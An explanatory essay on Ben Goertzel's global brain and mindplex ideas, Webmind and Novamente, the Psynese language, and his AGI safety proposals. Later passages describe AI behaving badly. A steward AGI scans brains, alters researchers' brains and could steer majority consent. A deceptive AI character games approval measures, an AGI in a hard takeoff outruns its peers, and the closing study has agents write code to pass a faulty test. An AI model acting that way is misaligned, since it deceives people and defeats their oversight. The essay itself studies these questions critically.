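# Ben Goertzel's Global Brain and Mindplex: Artificial General Intelligence Joined to Humanity

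## What is the global brain, and what did Goertzel add to it?

The global brain is the idea that people, computers and the networks joining them form, or will one day form, a single distributed intelligence with no person or machine in charge. Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician who moved into AI research, took up the idea in the 1990s and added a proposal to build thinking software, put it on the Internet and let it organise the rest of the global brain. In 2003 he named the joint mind he hoped for a "mindplex", a system in which each member has a mind of its own and so does the whole.

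Two other terms recur in his writing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can pursue many complex goals in many complex environments. In *Mindplexes* (2003), Goertzel emphasized the plurals "goals" and "environments". A chess program has one goal and one narrow environment, so it has no general intelligence, however well it plays. A general intelligence must apply what it learns in one setting to another. The Singularity is a predicted point at which technology, driven by AI, changes too fast for unaided people to follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge proposed the idea and, according to Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ*, thought an AI able to create a still more intelligent system might trigger it.

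### The idea before Goertzel

Heylighen (2012), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traced the comparison of society with a living body to Aristotle. He credited the phrase "global brain" to Peter Russell, a physicist interested in Eastern religions, who published a book of that name in 1982. Russell found 18 of the 19 characteristics of living organisms in human society. The exception was reproduction, since humanity had not yet colonised another planet. Technology played a small part in his account. He expected a higher level of mind to appear once enough people, connected closely enough, had raised their consciousness through practices such as meditation.

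Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also compared the number of neurons in the brain, which they put at about ten billion, with the number of people on Earth, which they expected to reach about ten billion soon. Heylighen gave this comparison little weight. The usual estimate for the brain is nearer 100 billion neurons, and similar numbers would not explain how a new level of organisation would arise.

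Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, had offered something closer to an explanation in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He used the term "metasystem transition" for the step at which former wholes become parts of a larger controlled whole, as single cells did when animals evolved. Turchin predicted that people would likewise join a global "superbeing" through direct connections between their nervous systems. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, gave a test for whether such a transition has happened, which is whether the system is explained more efficiently as a whole than part by part. A biologist explains what happens in a puddle of paramecia by talking about the individual cells. What happens in a human body could in principle be explained the same way, but it is far more efficient to talk about the body.

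Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, applied the idea to the World Wide Web. In 1996 he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that would let the Web learn from its users. If a reader opens two pages within a short interval, the software strengthens the link between them, or creates one if none exists. Links that nobody follows are no longer shown. The algorithms are modeled on Hebb's rule in neuroscience, which holds that a connection between two neurons strengthens when they fire in close succession. Heylighen and Goertzel met that year and founded the Global Brain Group, a mailing list that most of the people then writing on the subject joined.

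Goertzel found surprisingly little disagreement on that list about whether a global brain was coming. The members argued about whether it would be sane. Russell feared that a self-centred, materialistic civilisation would pass its faults on to the larger mind, and compared humanity to a cancer that kills its host. Turchin largely agreed. The biologist Gregory Stock thought that human selfishness was natural and that modern society was a success despite it. Mayer-Kress gave the most technical answer. He argued that subsystems always look after themselves, and that a larger order holds only if the communication between them is strong enough to stop any one of them from growing at the others' expense.

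### A network that becomes a mind

Goertzel set out his own version at length in a book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which he submitted in 2000 and which appeared on the last day of 2001 with a 2002 copyright. It grew out of an online manuscript, *Wild Computing* (1999), which he dated March 1997 to March 1999. Five of the manuscript's nine chapter titles, including "The Emerging Global Brain", recur almost word for word in the book's finished table of contents. But Goertzel changed some details. An imagined AI system that spans "tens of thousands of intranets" in the manuscript also spans tens of millions of home computers in the book. The manuscript is a good guide to the argument, but its wording and dates belong to the late 1990s and may not have survived into print.

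Goertzel's argument rests on the view that a mind is a pattern of organisation, which either a brain or a network of computers can carry. AI in the 1990s lacked hardware. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, he gave the example of a team that spends three years wiring together 100,000 of the best chips on sale when it starts. Chip speed doubles roughly every eighteen months, so by the time the team finishes, its machine matches only 25,000 new chips, and three years later a little over 6,000. The Web does not age in this way because its users keep replacing its parts. He argued that no single computer of the time could support human-level intelligence, but that all the computers on the Web together could.

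Goertzel thought the Web needed the right organisation, as well as power, to become a mind, and that engineers could supply that organisation. The brain's cortex contains many small columns of cells, and nobody would expect a working cortex from a pile of them connected at random. Similarly, a Web full of clever programs without the right organisation would be a place where AI lives, but not itself a mind. A program that read the Internet, understood much of it and wrote new material back would change its own environment. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described this as a way to seed the global brain. He thought nobody could build it outright, but real AI might jolt the Net into a different state.

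The last step in Goertzel's argument is the merger of people with the network. In passages from the book that organism.earth has collected, he expected the Internet's AI to work its way further into human affairs, taking people's questions, answers and working habits into its own processes, until machine and human intelligence formed "a single continuum of thought". He ranked the change with the coming of tools, language or civilisation, and wrote that it would eventually bring about "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it" in favour of a more flexible and powerful order of being. He also expected human evolution to fuse with that of the Web, so "as we know it" implies transformation rather than extinction. This is still an enormous consequence to attach to a software project, and the step that leads to it is the least worked out. Goertzel had a design for the thinking software,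 but his case for the merger rested mainly on the expectation that people who use such a network all day will become part of it.

Goertzel distinguished two things that could be called a global brain. A *global Web mind* is a thinking computer network that people talk to through their screens but are not part of. A *global societal mind*, which is what Russell meant, is human society itself becoming intelligent, with people as its parts. Goertzel focused on the Web mind and described two ways it could lead to the societal one. People might join physically, by copying their minds into computers or connecting their brains and senses to the network. Or they might join through their actions alone, as more of their work and leisure passed through the Web and left patterns in its memory. He thought some people were already joining in this second way. Since a societal mind would need communications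 technology to form at all, he concluded that the two kinds of mind were not so different.

### Three phases and a plan for the second

The book divides the development of the global brain into three phases, which Goertzel restated in 2003. In phase one, computers and networks help people interact with one another. Goertzel placed his own time in this phase and thought the sharing of ideas could grow much richer without a metasystem transition. Phase two is the intelligent Internet, in which computer systems have become a coherent mind, or a set of minds living in their own digital environment. Phase three is the Singularity, after which present human psychology would matter about as much as the psyche of a goose matters to modern society. He said his own work concerned the moves from one phase to the next, including how to build an AGI that turns the Net into a mind and how to make sure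 that the mind improves itself and has good aims.

The definitions leave out when people join the global brain. Goertzel's 2001 account adds this by describing two metasystem transitions. The Net first becomes a mind. That mind then fuses with the people who use it, because every thought they put into words goes into an AI system that elaborates it and connects it with statements from other people and machines.

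For phase two, Goertzel designed an architecture with three kinds of machine. The first is the client computers people use. Some only give access to the network, while others run smarter software that adapts to its user and works on pieces of larger AI problems. The second is commercial servers, which handle heavy routine business work such as payments and stock-keeping. The third is AI servers, grouped into clusters that are each a mind in their own right. The clusters share a language, assign problems to client machines and advise the commercial servers in real time. Some would rent out general intelligence to any business, while others would serve a single firm, such as Yahoo in Goertzel's example. He expected the traditional economy to disappear in the process, as buyers and sellers negotiated directly with the help of AI predictions and only the middlemen who dealt in information remained.

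### Webmind

Webmind was to be the first of those minds. Goertzel's company, first called Intelligenesis and later renamed after the program, began building it in New York in 1997. The Webmind AI Engine stored its knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Separate modules for reasoning, learning and language shared this network, so each could use what the others found. Goertzel hoped that the modules would go through a metasystem transition of their own and become a single mind. The first version was to converse in simple English, learn its users' preferences, exchange knowledge with other copies in a private language called KNOW, tune its own settings, and predict markets from the news. A companion program, Webworld, would let it use the processing power of ordinary computers across the Internet. Within a few years, Webmind was to start rewriting its own code, opening the way to the Singularity.

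Webmind Inc.'s seed funding covered only a few months, so the founders used pieces of the unfinished AI Engine to forecast financial markets. By Goertzel's count, private investors eventually put in about $21 million, and the AI team had between 20 and 50 people over its life. The company produced working software for search, document sorting and market prediction. In the spring of 2001, an overseas media firm pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment when, according to Webmind Inc., the two sides were already arranging the transfer. The company closed on 2 April without finishing the AI Engine, which was due in mid-2002.

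The crash in technology shares explains the timing of the closure better than the state of the software. A week after the closure, Goertzel admitted that machine intelligence had taken longer than he first projected, and that his academic work had not prepared him for engineering on that scale. Part of the team carried the design into a successor system, Novamente.

Three months after the collapse, Goertzel presented Webmind in Brussels at the 2001 Global Brain Workshop, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain*. The workshop, held from 3 to 5 July for at most thirty people, was the Global Brain Group's first meeting in person. Heylighen chaired it, and Goertzel sat on the committee. In a 2011 interview with Heylighen for H+ Magazine, Goertzel described his talk as a vision of powerful AI systems that deliberately guide the intelligence of the world's networks. That emphasis was his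 addition to the subject. Principia Cybernetica, the online project to which Heylighen and Turchin belonged, distinguished AI, which aims at an independent intelligence, from global-brain research, which tries to amplify the intelligence people already have. Goertzel wanted to amplify human intelligence by building an independent AI.

Carl Henning Reschke of the University of Witten/Herdecke reviewed *Creating Internet Intelligence* favorably in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* in 2005. He called it well written and Goertzel an exceptional thinker, though some parts seemed to him merely stuck together. (Most of the manuscript's chapters had begun as separate informal articles.) Reschke's main criticism was that Goertzel often alludes to evolution but never discusses it. This is a real gap in the plan. If populations of programs are to meet, compete and combine across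 the Internet, selection among them will help determine what sort of mind emerges, so an engineer who wants a good mind needs some account of what gets selected.

### The forecast

In the *Wild Computing* manuscript, Goertzel estimated that the first stage, a Web mind still separate from its users, was "maybe five to twenty years" away. Counted from 1999, that is between 2004 and 2019. In April 2001, after his company had closed, he wrote that it would be cowardly not to give an estimate, and he bet on no more than ten years.

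Both dates passed without a Web mind. By Goertzel's test, the Net would be a mind when the best way to explain any part of it was by reference to the whole, and in 2011 people still explained events online by pointing to particular sites, companies and programs. Heylighen, writing at about that time, thought Wikipedia was approaching the "world memory" that H. G. Wells had imagined in the 1930s, but was still far from an active, autonomous global brain. Parts of Goertzel's phase-two plan have come closer to happening. Businesses now rent general-purpose AI from large clusters of servers, much as he sketched, but this has not yet turned the Internet into a mind.

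In a later book, Goertzel still placed the global brain in the future and expected early AGI systems, groups of people and more specialised AI to form it together. Others have since also argued that advances in AI will lead to a global brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) assumes that AI will keep getting smarter and that the smartest systems will spread through the leading apps and search engines, and concludes that people "wired in" to them will become part of a global brain.

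## What is a mindplex, and how would people and AI form one?

Goertzel credited the word "mindplex" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was then working on how to keep self-improving AI friendly to people. Goertzel's 2003 definition describes a mindplex as a group of intelligent systems that interact tightly, often exchanging large amounts of information. Each member must have its own "theater of consciousness" and control its own actions, and the group as a whole must also have an active theater of consciousness and a powerful control system.

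In a mindplex, the whole and its parts would both be extremely powerful, and neither level would dominate. Some people told Goertzel that human minds or human societies were already mindplexes, but he disagreed because one level dominates in each. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had described a mind as a society of simpler agents, and some psychologists divide a personality into subpersonalities, but in a healthy person those parts serve the whole. In a social group, the people dominate. The group has some awareness and self-control, but it thinks far more crudely than its members and has most of its effect by influencing them.

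| System | The members | The whole | Dominant level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual mind | Simple processes or subpersonalities | A full personality | The whole |
| Social group | Full personalities | Some awareness and self-control | The members |
| Mindplex | Full minds | Also a full mind | Neither |

Goertzel's two conditions leave out the balance between levels, although he relied on that balance to exclude ordinary minds and societies. He also gave no way to measure it, so two people could disagree about whether the same network had become a mindplex.

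### The theatre of consciousness

The phrase "theatre of consciousness" comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In his model, many specialised processes work at once, like an audience in the dark facing a lit stage. Items compete for a place on this stage, which Baars calls the global workspace, and the mind broadcasts one item at a time to all the processes. A person who smells smoke while reading can remember the stove, plan a way out and shout a warning because the smell reaches memory, planning and speech.

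Goertzel had a software version in mind. Novamente, the successor to Webmind, stored its knowledge in nodes and links that he called Atoms. Each Atom had one value for its probability and the amount of evidence behind it, and another for how much attention it should get. About two dozen processes worked on the same Atoms. Goertzel expected that, as the attention values changed, one set of Atoms would use most of the machine's resources at any given time, and he called this set a "moving bubble of attention". Any process could work on anything inside it, so the system could bring together the results of reasoning, perception and language there.

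This describes only what a theatre does, so a group of minds could have one in this engineering sense without experiencing anything. But Goertzel expected a mindplex spanning the Internet to have experiences, and wrote of a greater mind with feelings and ambitions of its own.

Human organisations may already have something like a workspace. Wallace (2006) argued in *Machine Hyperconsciousness* that an individual animal has only one, whereas a human institution can have several at once but generally works far more slowly than the people in it. A hospital can deal with a budget crisis and an outbreak of infection on the same afternoon through different committees, but each may take days to reach a decision. If Wallace is right, an AGI at the centre of a human network would mainly add speed and a single focus. Wallace also expected that machines could run several workspaces as fast as an individual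 mind runs one, in a few hundred milliseconds. A mindplex might then have several centres of attention, which Goertzel's definition allows but does not require.

### Two routes

Goertzel described two ways a mindplex could form. Communications technology could connect people more tightly, with an AGI at the centre of their network serving as the theatre of consciousness for the whole. Or a society of AI systems could communicate so richly with each other that they became a mindplex without any people in it.

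Goertzel thought it likely that a family of AI systems would form a mindplex of its own and then act as a single member of a larger one that includes humanity. He assumed that computing and communications would keep getting more powerful and cheaper for at least the next century. If so, he thought that century would very likely bring both AGI at or above the human level and direct links between brains and computers.

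Goertzel worked out the AI route in much more detail and then used it as a model for the human one.

### How AI systems would share a thought

People have to put their thoughts into words to share them. Two Novamente systems store knowledge in the same form, so it seems that one could copy the relevant Atoms to the other. To share the thought that willows are thirsty, in the gardener's sense that they draw a lot of water from the soil, the sender would copy its Atoms for "willow" and "thirsty" and the link between them.

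A sender would have to copy its whole mind to send one thought exactly, because an Atom gets most of its meaning from its links to other Atoms. "Thirsty" means little without "water", "roots" and "soil", which have links of their own. If each Atom led to twenty new ones, the sender would be copying 8,000 Atoms at the third step and 3.2 million at the fifth.

Goertzel's solution was a language called Psynese, built around a shared vocabulary. The vocabulary is a collection of Atoms that approximate the most important ones in a community of AI systems. A special Novamente, the vocabulary server, stores them. The message about willows would then go as follows:

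1. The sender searches the shared vocabulary for the closest match to each of its own concepts. It finds "willow", which fits.
2. It also finds "thirsty", but the shared concept describes an animal that wants a drink. The sender can try another vocabulary, or keep its own concept and define it.
3. If it keeps its own, it sends a link from the shared "willow" to its private "thirsty", along with links from "thirsty" to shared concepts such as "absorbs water" and "dries out soil".
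4. If one of those shared concepts is also a poor fit, the sender defines that one too. It stops when the shared meanings are close enough to what it has in mind.

Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013), in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, worked out how the receiver interprets a message. For each shared concept, the receiver looks at the important links around it and searches its own memory for a concept with similar links. The message also includes the sender's degree of belief in the statement and a timestamp that identifies which version of each shared concept the sender used. Both sides are approximating, so the receiver may form a slightly different idea of a thirsty willow. Psynese makes such misunderstandings easier to repair but cannot rule them out.

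Goertzel still expected AI systems to understand one another much better than people understand one another. A Psynese message is a network, so the receiver does not have to work out its grammar. The message has no words like "this" or "it", whose meaning depends on context, because the sender can point directly to the Atom it means. When a concept is ambiguous, the sender can add a few links to clarify it.

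The 2013 version also lets two systems query each other's minds without a server. This works well in a small community, but a thousand systems form 499,500 pairs, each of which would have to settle its own differences. With a common vocabulary, each system needs only one set of translations. Goertzel and his co-authors compared the move to a common vocabulary to the point in history when people found dictionaries more efficient than settling every disagreement about a word between themselves.

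### Turning the dictionary into a mind

Goertzel thought that a community of AI systems with a shared vocabulary might become a mindplex spontaneously, but he did not want to rely on that. He proposed giving each vocabulary server a full Novamente mind, with its own goals, feelings and theatre of consciousness. The contents of this mind would be a kind of "nonlinear weighted average" of what the community's members think. It would influence the members by changing their language, Psynese, which Goertzel expected them to think in at least as much as people think in words.

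Suppose the server for a community of gardening AIs has the goal of saving water. The AIs keep having to define "thirsty" for plants, so the server adds a shared concept, "thirsty plant", and links it to "unsuitable for dry gardens". The AIs adopt the concept because it saves them from defining the term each time, and they adopt its link too. AIs that had never factored in water use begin to recommend fewer willows, although the server never ordered them to.

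Goertzel concluded too quickly that such a community clearly meets his definition. The editor of an influential dictionary also collects words from a community and sends definitions back to it, but nobody calls the editor the community's mind. The case for the server is stronger, because it draws on the members' thoughts directly and its changes affect their reasoning. But it might still be just one unusually powerful member. By Goertzel's own test for a metasystem transition, the community would have to be easier to explain as a whole than member by member, and he did not show that it would be. He wrote that he would have very little faith in his own speculations about how such a mindplex would behave.

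The members also need some protection from the server. If they accept everything it offers, they will grow more and more alike, and the whole will come to dominate. Each member therefore has to decide which shared knowledge to accept and which to refuse to preserve its individuality, a problem the 2013 book calls "personality filtering." A cautious system might routinely accept only statements in which the server has very high confidence, roughly its facts and not its opinions. Another might accept only small pieces of knowledge that it can examine as they arrive. Goertzel and colleagues regarded these as rules of thumb. Neither rule would have stopped the server in the gardening example, since the link it added was small and the server could have stated it with confidence.

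Goertzel also imagined that AI minds might go beyond conversation by temporarily adopting one another's goals, or by fusing into a group mind and later separating, fundamentally changed. While fully fused, they would not be a mindplex, because the members would no longer have their own theatres of consciousness.

### Putting people in the network

Goertzel used the Novamente community as a metaphor for a mindplex that includes people. A mediating AGI would replace the vocabulary server. Its theatre of consciousness would contain ideas that individual people had built, or that emerged from combining those ideas. It would use these to form new ideas that guide people's thoughts and actions to serve its own goals.

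Suppose thousands of gardeners are discussing a dry summer online. The AGI reads their reports, connects one grower's method of covering the soil with another's moisture readings, and works out how to keep young trees alive on half the usual water. It names the new method and adds it to the databases and discussions they use. The gardeners try it and report what happened, which gives the AGI more data.

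People who wanted to use the same databases, mailing lists and changing vocabulary as others would have to use the AGI's products, and so take part in its patterns of activity, though the AGI would not force anyone to do anything.

The comparison with Psynese is inexact in several ways. Novamentes could hardly exchange complex ideas without the vocabulary server, so changing the vocabulary would affect them strongly. Gardeners, however, can talk to each other directly, in a language that nobody owns. A mediating AGI could greatly influence which ideas reached a large audience, but it could not stop private conversation or quickly change what ordinary words mean.

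It would also have a poorer view of its members. A vocabulary server can query an Atom and its links, but an AGI on the Internet has to infer what people think from what they write and do there, and people exaggerate and leave things out. Information would reach people slowly too, because they have to read an explanation, understand it and remember it, whereas a Novamente can import a concept as data. Someone typing and reading at a screen exchanges very little information by a computer's standards, so it is doubtful that people connected in this way would meet the first condition of the definition.

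Goertzel expected that direct links between brains and computers would make human communication more like Psynese, and the mediating AGI more like a vocabulary server. Such links could make communication faster, but they would not give people a common format. Two Novamentes are built from the same kinds of Atoms, while each human brain develops its own way of representing a willow, so the AGI would have to learn to translate between people's brains. Goertzel accepted that his metaphor had limits, but thought it stronger than the usual comparisons of the global brain with a human brain or a society. It does at least suggest how the whole could influence its members without commanding them.

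### Later versions of the idea

The mediating AGI reappeared in *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013), a short statement from the Global Brain Institute, a research group in Brussels. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) posted it in January of that year. An AGI, or a community of them, would study what people post and do on the Internet and serve as the "central conscious theater" of the global brain, making it more unified and giving it more explicit goals. The AGI could in turn become more intelligent by interacting with the people, software and content online. The statement suggested that OpenCog, an open-source AI framework Goertzel was working on, might be suitable. It did not mention the balance between the levels that had set a mindplex apart in 2003.

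In *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2020) again described a mindplex as having two levels, individual humans or AIs and a collective global brain, with a coherent theatre of consciousness at each level. They drew new evidence from non-ordinary consciousness, which includes states in which several people feel they have merged into one. They thought such experiences reveal something about the nature of mind that engineers could build into a mindplex. They also proposed running its AI on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. Reports of merging may suggest what belonging to a mindplex would be like, but they are weak evidence about how to build one, since people can feel merged without sharing any information or control.

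Goertzel's opening article for the online magazine Mindplex (2023) defined a mindplex more loosely, as a mind more unified than human society but less unified than an individual. His example was close friends in 2050 who share every thought and feeling through brain implants. He also called the magazine a form of mindplex, because its contributors would keep their independence while the whole developed an understanding beyond any one of them, though he admitted that any subculture does this to some extent. The 2003 definition would exclude a magazine, which has no powerful control system or theatre separate from the people who run it.

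### How much of it exists

In 2003 Novamente consisted of a 2,000-page design document and roughly 50,000 lines of code, which implemented about a quarter of the design. A company called Biomind was using the code to analyse biological data. Goertzel warned that the complete system, like any other AI system, might not work as expected.

The design developed into CogPrime, which his team began to build within OpenCog. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime*, described it as partially implemented. By 2013, the communication method, Psynese, was more detailed than it had been in 2003, but the 2013 book still discussed its practical uses as possibilities, such as pooling what a group of virtual pets had learned or letting two systems that learn language in different ways share their knowledge. The book's passage on mindplexes repeats the 2003 article almost word for word, with "CogPrime" in place of "Novamente",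 and still leaves their psychology to future experiments, which had not begun.

Goertzel's more recent system, OpenCog Hyperon, is a mostly new version of OpenCog. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) recalled Goertzel's old idea that AGI systems on a decentralised network could be the "cognitive hub" of a global brain. Their overview has headings on language learning and understanding other minds, but none that mention Psynese or mindplexes.

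Hyperon does have parts that would be useful for Psynese. Its store of knowledge, the Atomspace, can spread over many machines and, as Goertzel wrote in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), can be decentralised in some versions. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) presents Hyperon's own programming language, MeTTa, as the lowest-level language in which it thinks. Two Hyperon systems could exchange pieces of MeTTa much as two Novamentes would have exchanged Atoms. But they would have the same problem with "thirsty", because sharing a programming language would not give them the same concepts. They would still need a shared vocabulary, and a server with a mind of its own to turn the community into a mindplex.

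## Why would an AI tied to humanity be safer?

Goertzel's case for safety began as an answer to Russell's fear that the global brain would inherit human selfishness. In the late 1990s he told the Global Brain Group that the sanity of a global Web brain was "an engineering problem". He reasoned that an insane person's view of the world conflicts too much with other people's, and that the parts of their personality often conflict too. A global brain has no outside society to fit into, so he judged its sanity only by how well its parts fit together and understood one another. Engineers and AI programs could look for misunderstandings between the parts and repair them while the system ran, which doctors can do for human brains only crudely.

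A system could meet this definition of harmony and still do harm. An efficient army, for example, harms the people it attacks even though its units understand one another very well. Goertzel worried more about commercial pressure. He thought the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest one, and that this pressure might stop engineers from building it well. He hoped that a sane Web mind would make society saner, and that a saner society would be less likely to let greed take over the Web mind. But this feedback could also work in reverse if the first Web mind served profit.

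### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, considered what an advanced AI should want. He used "transcension" to mean a fundamental change in life and mind through technology, at any speed, with the Singularity as a fast example. He saw two serious options, both AGIs. The "AI Buddha" would repeatedly rewrite itself, under a good guiding principle, until it was vastly more intelligent than people. The "AI Big Brother" would rule humanity, keep the peace and stop anyone from building dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred the Buddha, although he thought it was riskier.

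The Buddha's principle was Voluntary Joyous Growth, which means maximising happiness, growth and choice together. Maximising happiness alone might turn the universe into one endless wave of pleasure, with no minds left in it, so Goertzel added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that valued only happiness and growth might painlessly replace people with happier and more productive minds. He therefore added choice, because he thought people should be free to decide their own future, even if they choose to be unhappy.

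Goertzel wanted a principle this abstract because he expected the AI to rewrite itself many times. He thought a specific rule such as "be nice to humans" was unlikely to survive those rewrites, and he proposed testing this intuition on simple self-modifying AIs. He may be right, but an abstract principle also protects people less, because many different outcomes satisfy it.

The problem arises when wills conflict. Goertzel's rule was to side with whoever's choice would lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. Suppose, for illustration, that a town of 1,000 people and one enormous AI both want the output of the same power station. Each person would gain 1 unit of happiness and growth from it, and the AI would gain 50,000. The table also shows what happens if each being that gets its way adds a bonus for choice.

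| Bonus for each satisfied choice | Total if the town gets the power | Total if the AI gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 50,010 |
| 50 | 51,000 | 50,050 |

The town wins only with the largest bonus, and it would lose again if the AI grew by a few per cent. Any fixed value for choice has this problem, because a large enough mind outweighs it.

Goertzel answered that the AI would still take people's choices into account. He also considered a stricter version that puts choice first and considers happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. That would not help the town, which is in a conflict. He also expected the principle to lead to moderate compassion, because kindness encourages others to contribute to joy and growth, much as members of a small tribe survive better by looking after one another. But members of a tribe are roughly equal in power. An AI would have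 this reason to be kind to people only while they had something worthwhile to contribute.

In practice, Goertzel favoured making every effort to let people keep living on Earth as they do now if they wished. He doubted that anyone could guarantee this after a Transcension, and thought the right course was to persuade the majority that the risk was worth taking.

### The steward mindplex

Goertzel included the global brain in the more cautious of his two plans, which he called Cautious Developmentalism. Under this plan, humanity would keep life roughly as it is and explore transformative technologies very slowly. An AGI called the Singularity Steward would enforce this. It would be somewhat smarter than people, depend on them for its survival, and improve itself only if there were an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. Goertzel thought it much easier to build an AI that stays the same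 than one that changes itself safely.

The steward would reduce disease and hunger, and search surveillance data for anyone close to building something catastrophic. Goertzel imagined that it might scan brains worldwide for murderous thoughts, or for ideas about how to build self-modifying AI. In extreme cases, it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. It would experiment with the restricted technologies alongside selected scientists, and would allow a move towards the Transcension only if the vast majority of people agreed.

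Goertzel proposed that a mindplex, with its strong minds at both levels, should do this job. He called it the "Global Brain Singularity Steward Mindplex". He had lost some of his enthusiasm for the global brain since the late 1990s, and this role gave the idea a new purpose. The members would be all the people on Earth and a central AGI, which would combine people's thoughts and send the results back to them, like the mediating AGI he had described in 2003. The mindplex would promote Voluntary Joyous Growth while holding off a premature Transcension. It would draw on the whole species' thoughts and feelings, and might help create the rational, ethical institutions that people had not managed to create alone.

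The main safeguard in this plan is the consent of the majority, but the steward would help to shape what the majority thinks. If it favoured a Transcension, it could spend years sending people ideas that made one attractive and then ask for their agreement. Goertzel did not address this problem. He did worry that some power bloc would build the steward to serve its own interests, and he saw two ways to avoid that. One was to make the world's politics more rational first, which is part of what he hoped the steward would achieve. The other was to rely on a small group with good intentions, but he could only hope that such a group would emerge.

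Goertzel wanted more research before choosing between the two plans. He proposed that people study AI below the human level, publish what they learned and discuss it widely. If self-modifying AGI then looked too dangerous, they should build a steward, quite possibly as a mindplex. Otherwise, they should build AGI as fast as possible.

### Raising an AGI on the network

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) made the tie to humanity part of how engineers would develop any AGI. They claimed that their nine measures together should make "Friendliness" (Yudkowsky's term for AI that acts for human benefit) more likely, though they could not estimate by how much and did not think anyone could guarantee it.

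An AGI that understood its own code might improve it, and so become better at making the next improvement. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages of this process to go slowly, with the AGI consulting people and other AGIs as it changed itself. They thought that an AGI closely involved with others would be less likely to veer off in an unexpected direction. This is almost the opposite of "boxing", in which researchers cut an AI off from the world to keep it harmless. Goertzel and Pitt's approach works only if the AGI has a strong built-in wish to consult, which a self-modifying AGI could change.

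The network would also let many people teach an AGI at once, by reacting to characters it controlled in online worlds. Goertzel and Pitt suggested gauging approval roughly by counting how often people came back to a character and how often they helped it reach its goals. They admitted that social acceptance is hard to measure. A charming but deceptive character would score well on both measures.

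A third measure was to gather people's values online, through direct questions and their reactions to real and imagined situations, and use the results in the AGI's top-level goals. Goertzel and Pitt pointed to New Zealand, where the police invited the public in 2007 to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki.

All this contact could teach an AGI what people value without making it care about those values. Farmers can know what pigs like and still send them to slaughter. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis drew a similar parallel with how humans treat less intelligent creatures, and concluded that a vastly superior mind would almost certainly not worry about benefiting humans. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the AGI to have explicit, fairly stable goals that would govern much of its activity, though they accepted that its other processes might still lead it to act against those goals. On this plan,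 the network helps decide the goals, but the AGI's design has to make it pursue them.

### Blending values or extrapolating them

People disagree about values, so someone has to combine their values into one set of goals. Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which highly intelligent software would work out, roughly, what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together. Goertzel and Pitt thought programming the software would take too many subtle judgement calls, and saw no strong reason to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree.

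Their alternative was Coherent Blended Volition, in which people combine their views themselves through long discussion. The result is meant to be a new whole that keeps the essentials of each view, rather than an average. Everyone involved has to agree that it includes enough of their own view.

Suppose one group wants to ban meat and another wants to keep raising cattle. Yudkowsky's software would predict what both groups would want if they were wiser, and might conclude that one was mistaken. Under Goertzel and Pitt's proposal, the two groups would talk until they found a way of treating animals that both could accept.

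Online debate rarely goes like that. Goertzel and Pitt themselves complained that the Internet lets users stay among the like-minded, that short messages discourage careful thought, and that search engines show people what they already believe. As a remedy, they pointed to a method that had helped end apartheid in South Africa peacefully, in which people with opposed views explore possible futures together in detail and come to understand one another. But strangers on the Internet can leave, unlike South Africans, who had to go on sharing a country. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that an AGI might moderate the discussions, which would give it influence over the debate that sets its own goals.

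Even a successful discussion could produce bad values. Goertzel made this point himself in 2004, when he objected to basing an AI's ethics on a human consensus. He pointed out that most people once thought slavery was ethical, and he considered belief in God a widespread delusion that AGIs should not inherit. He also saw no political institution that could free humanity from its delusions. Blended volition needs something close to such an institution, and Goertzel and Pitt had only early ideas for one.

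### Can AIs keep one another in check?

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one went wrong the others could correct it. The idea came from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. It would work best if the AGIs could easily inspect one another's thoughts, which was one reason for Psynese.

They acknowledged that this gives no protection against a "hard takeoff", in which one AGI becomes far more intelligent very quickly while its values change. For example, if one of several equally capable AGIs began doubling its ability every week, and the others took five weeks to notice and agree on a response, it would by then be 32 times as capable as each of them. Goertzel and Pitt replied that one AGI might find it hard to seize the computers the others controlled, so the others might still have time to react.

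They also recommended developing AGI early, while slow hardware would limit its progress and give ethical research time to keep up. The person who posted a forum link to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* thought the approach would fail in a hard takeoff, or if a lot of unused computing power was available when AGI arrived. A commenter there added that the advice to hurry suited Goertzel's own interests. The period of slow hardware has largely passed, and some of the world's richest companies are now building huge computing centres for AI.

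A community can police its members only if they keep behaving well when they share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions to report a faulty test and not to write code just to pass it.

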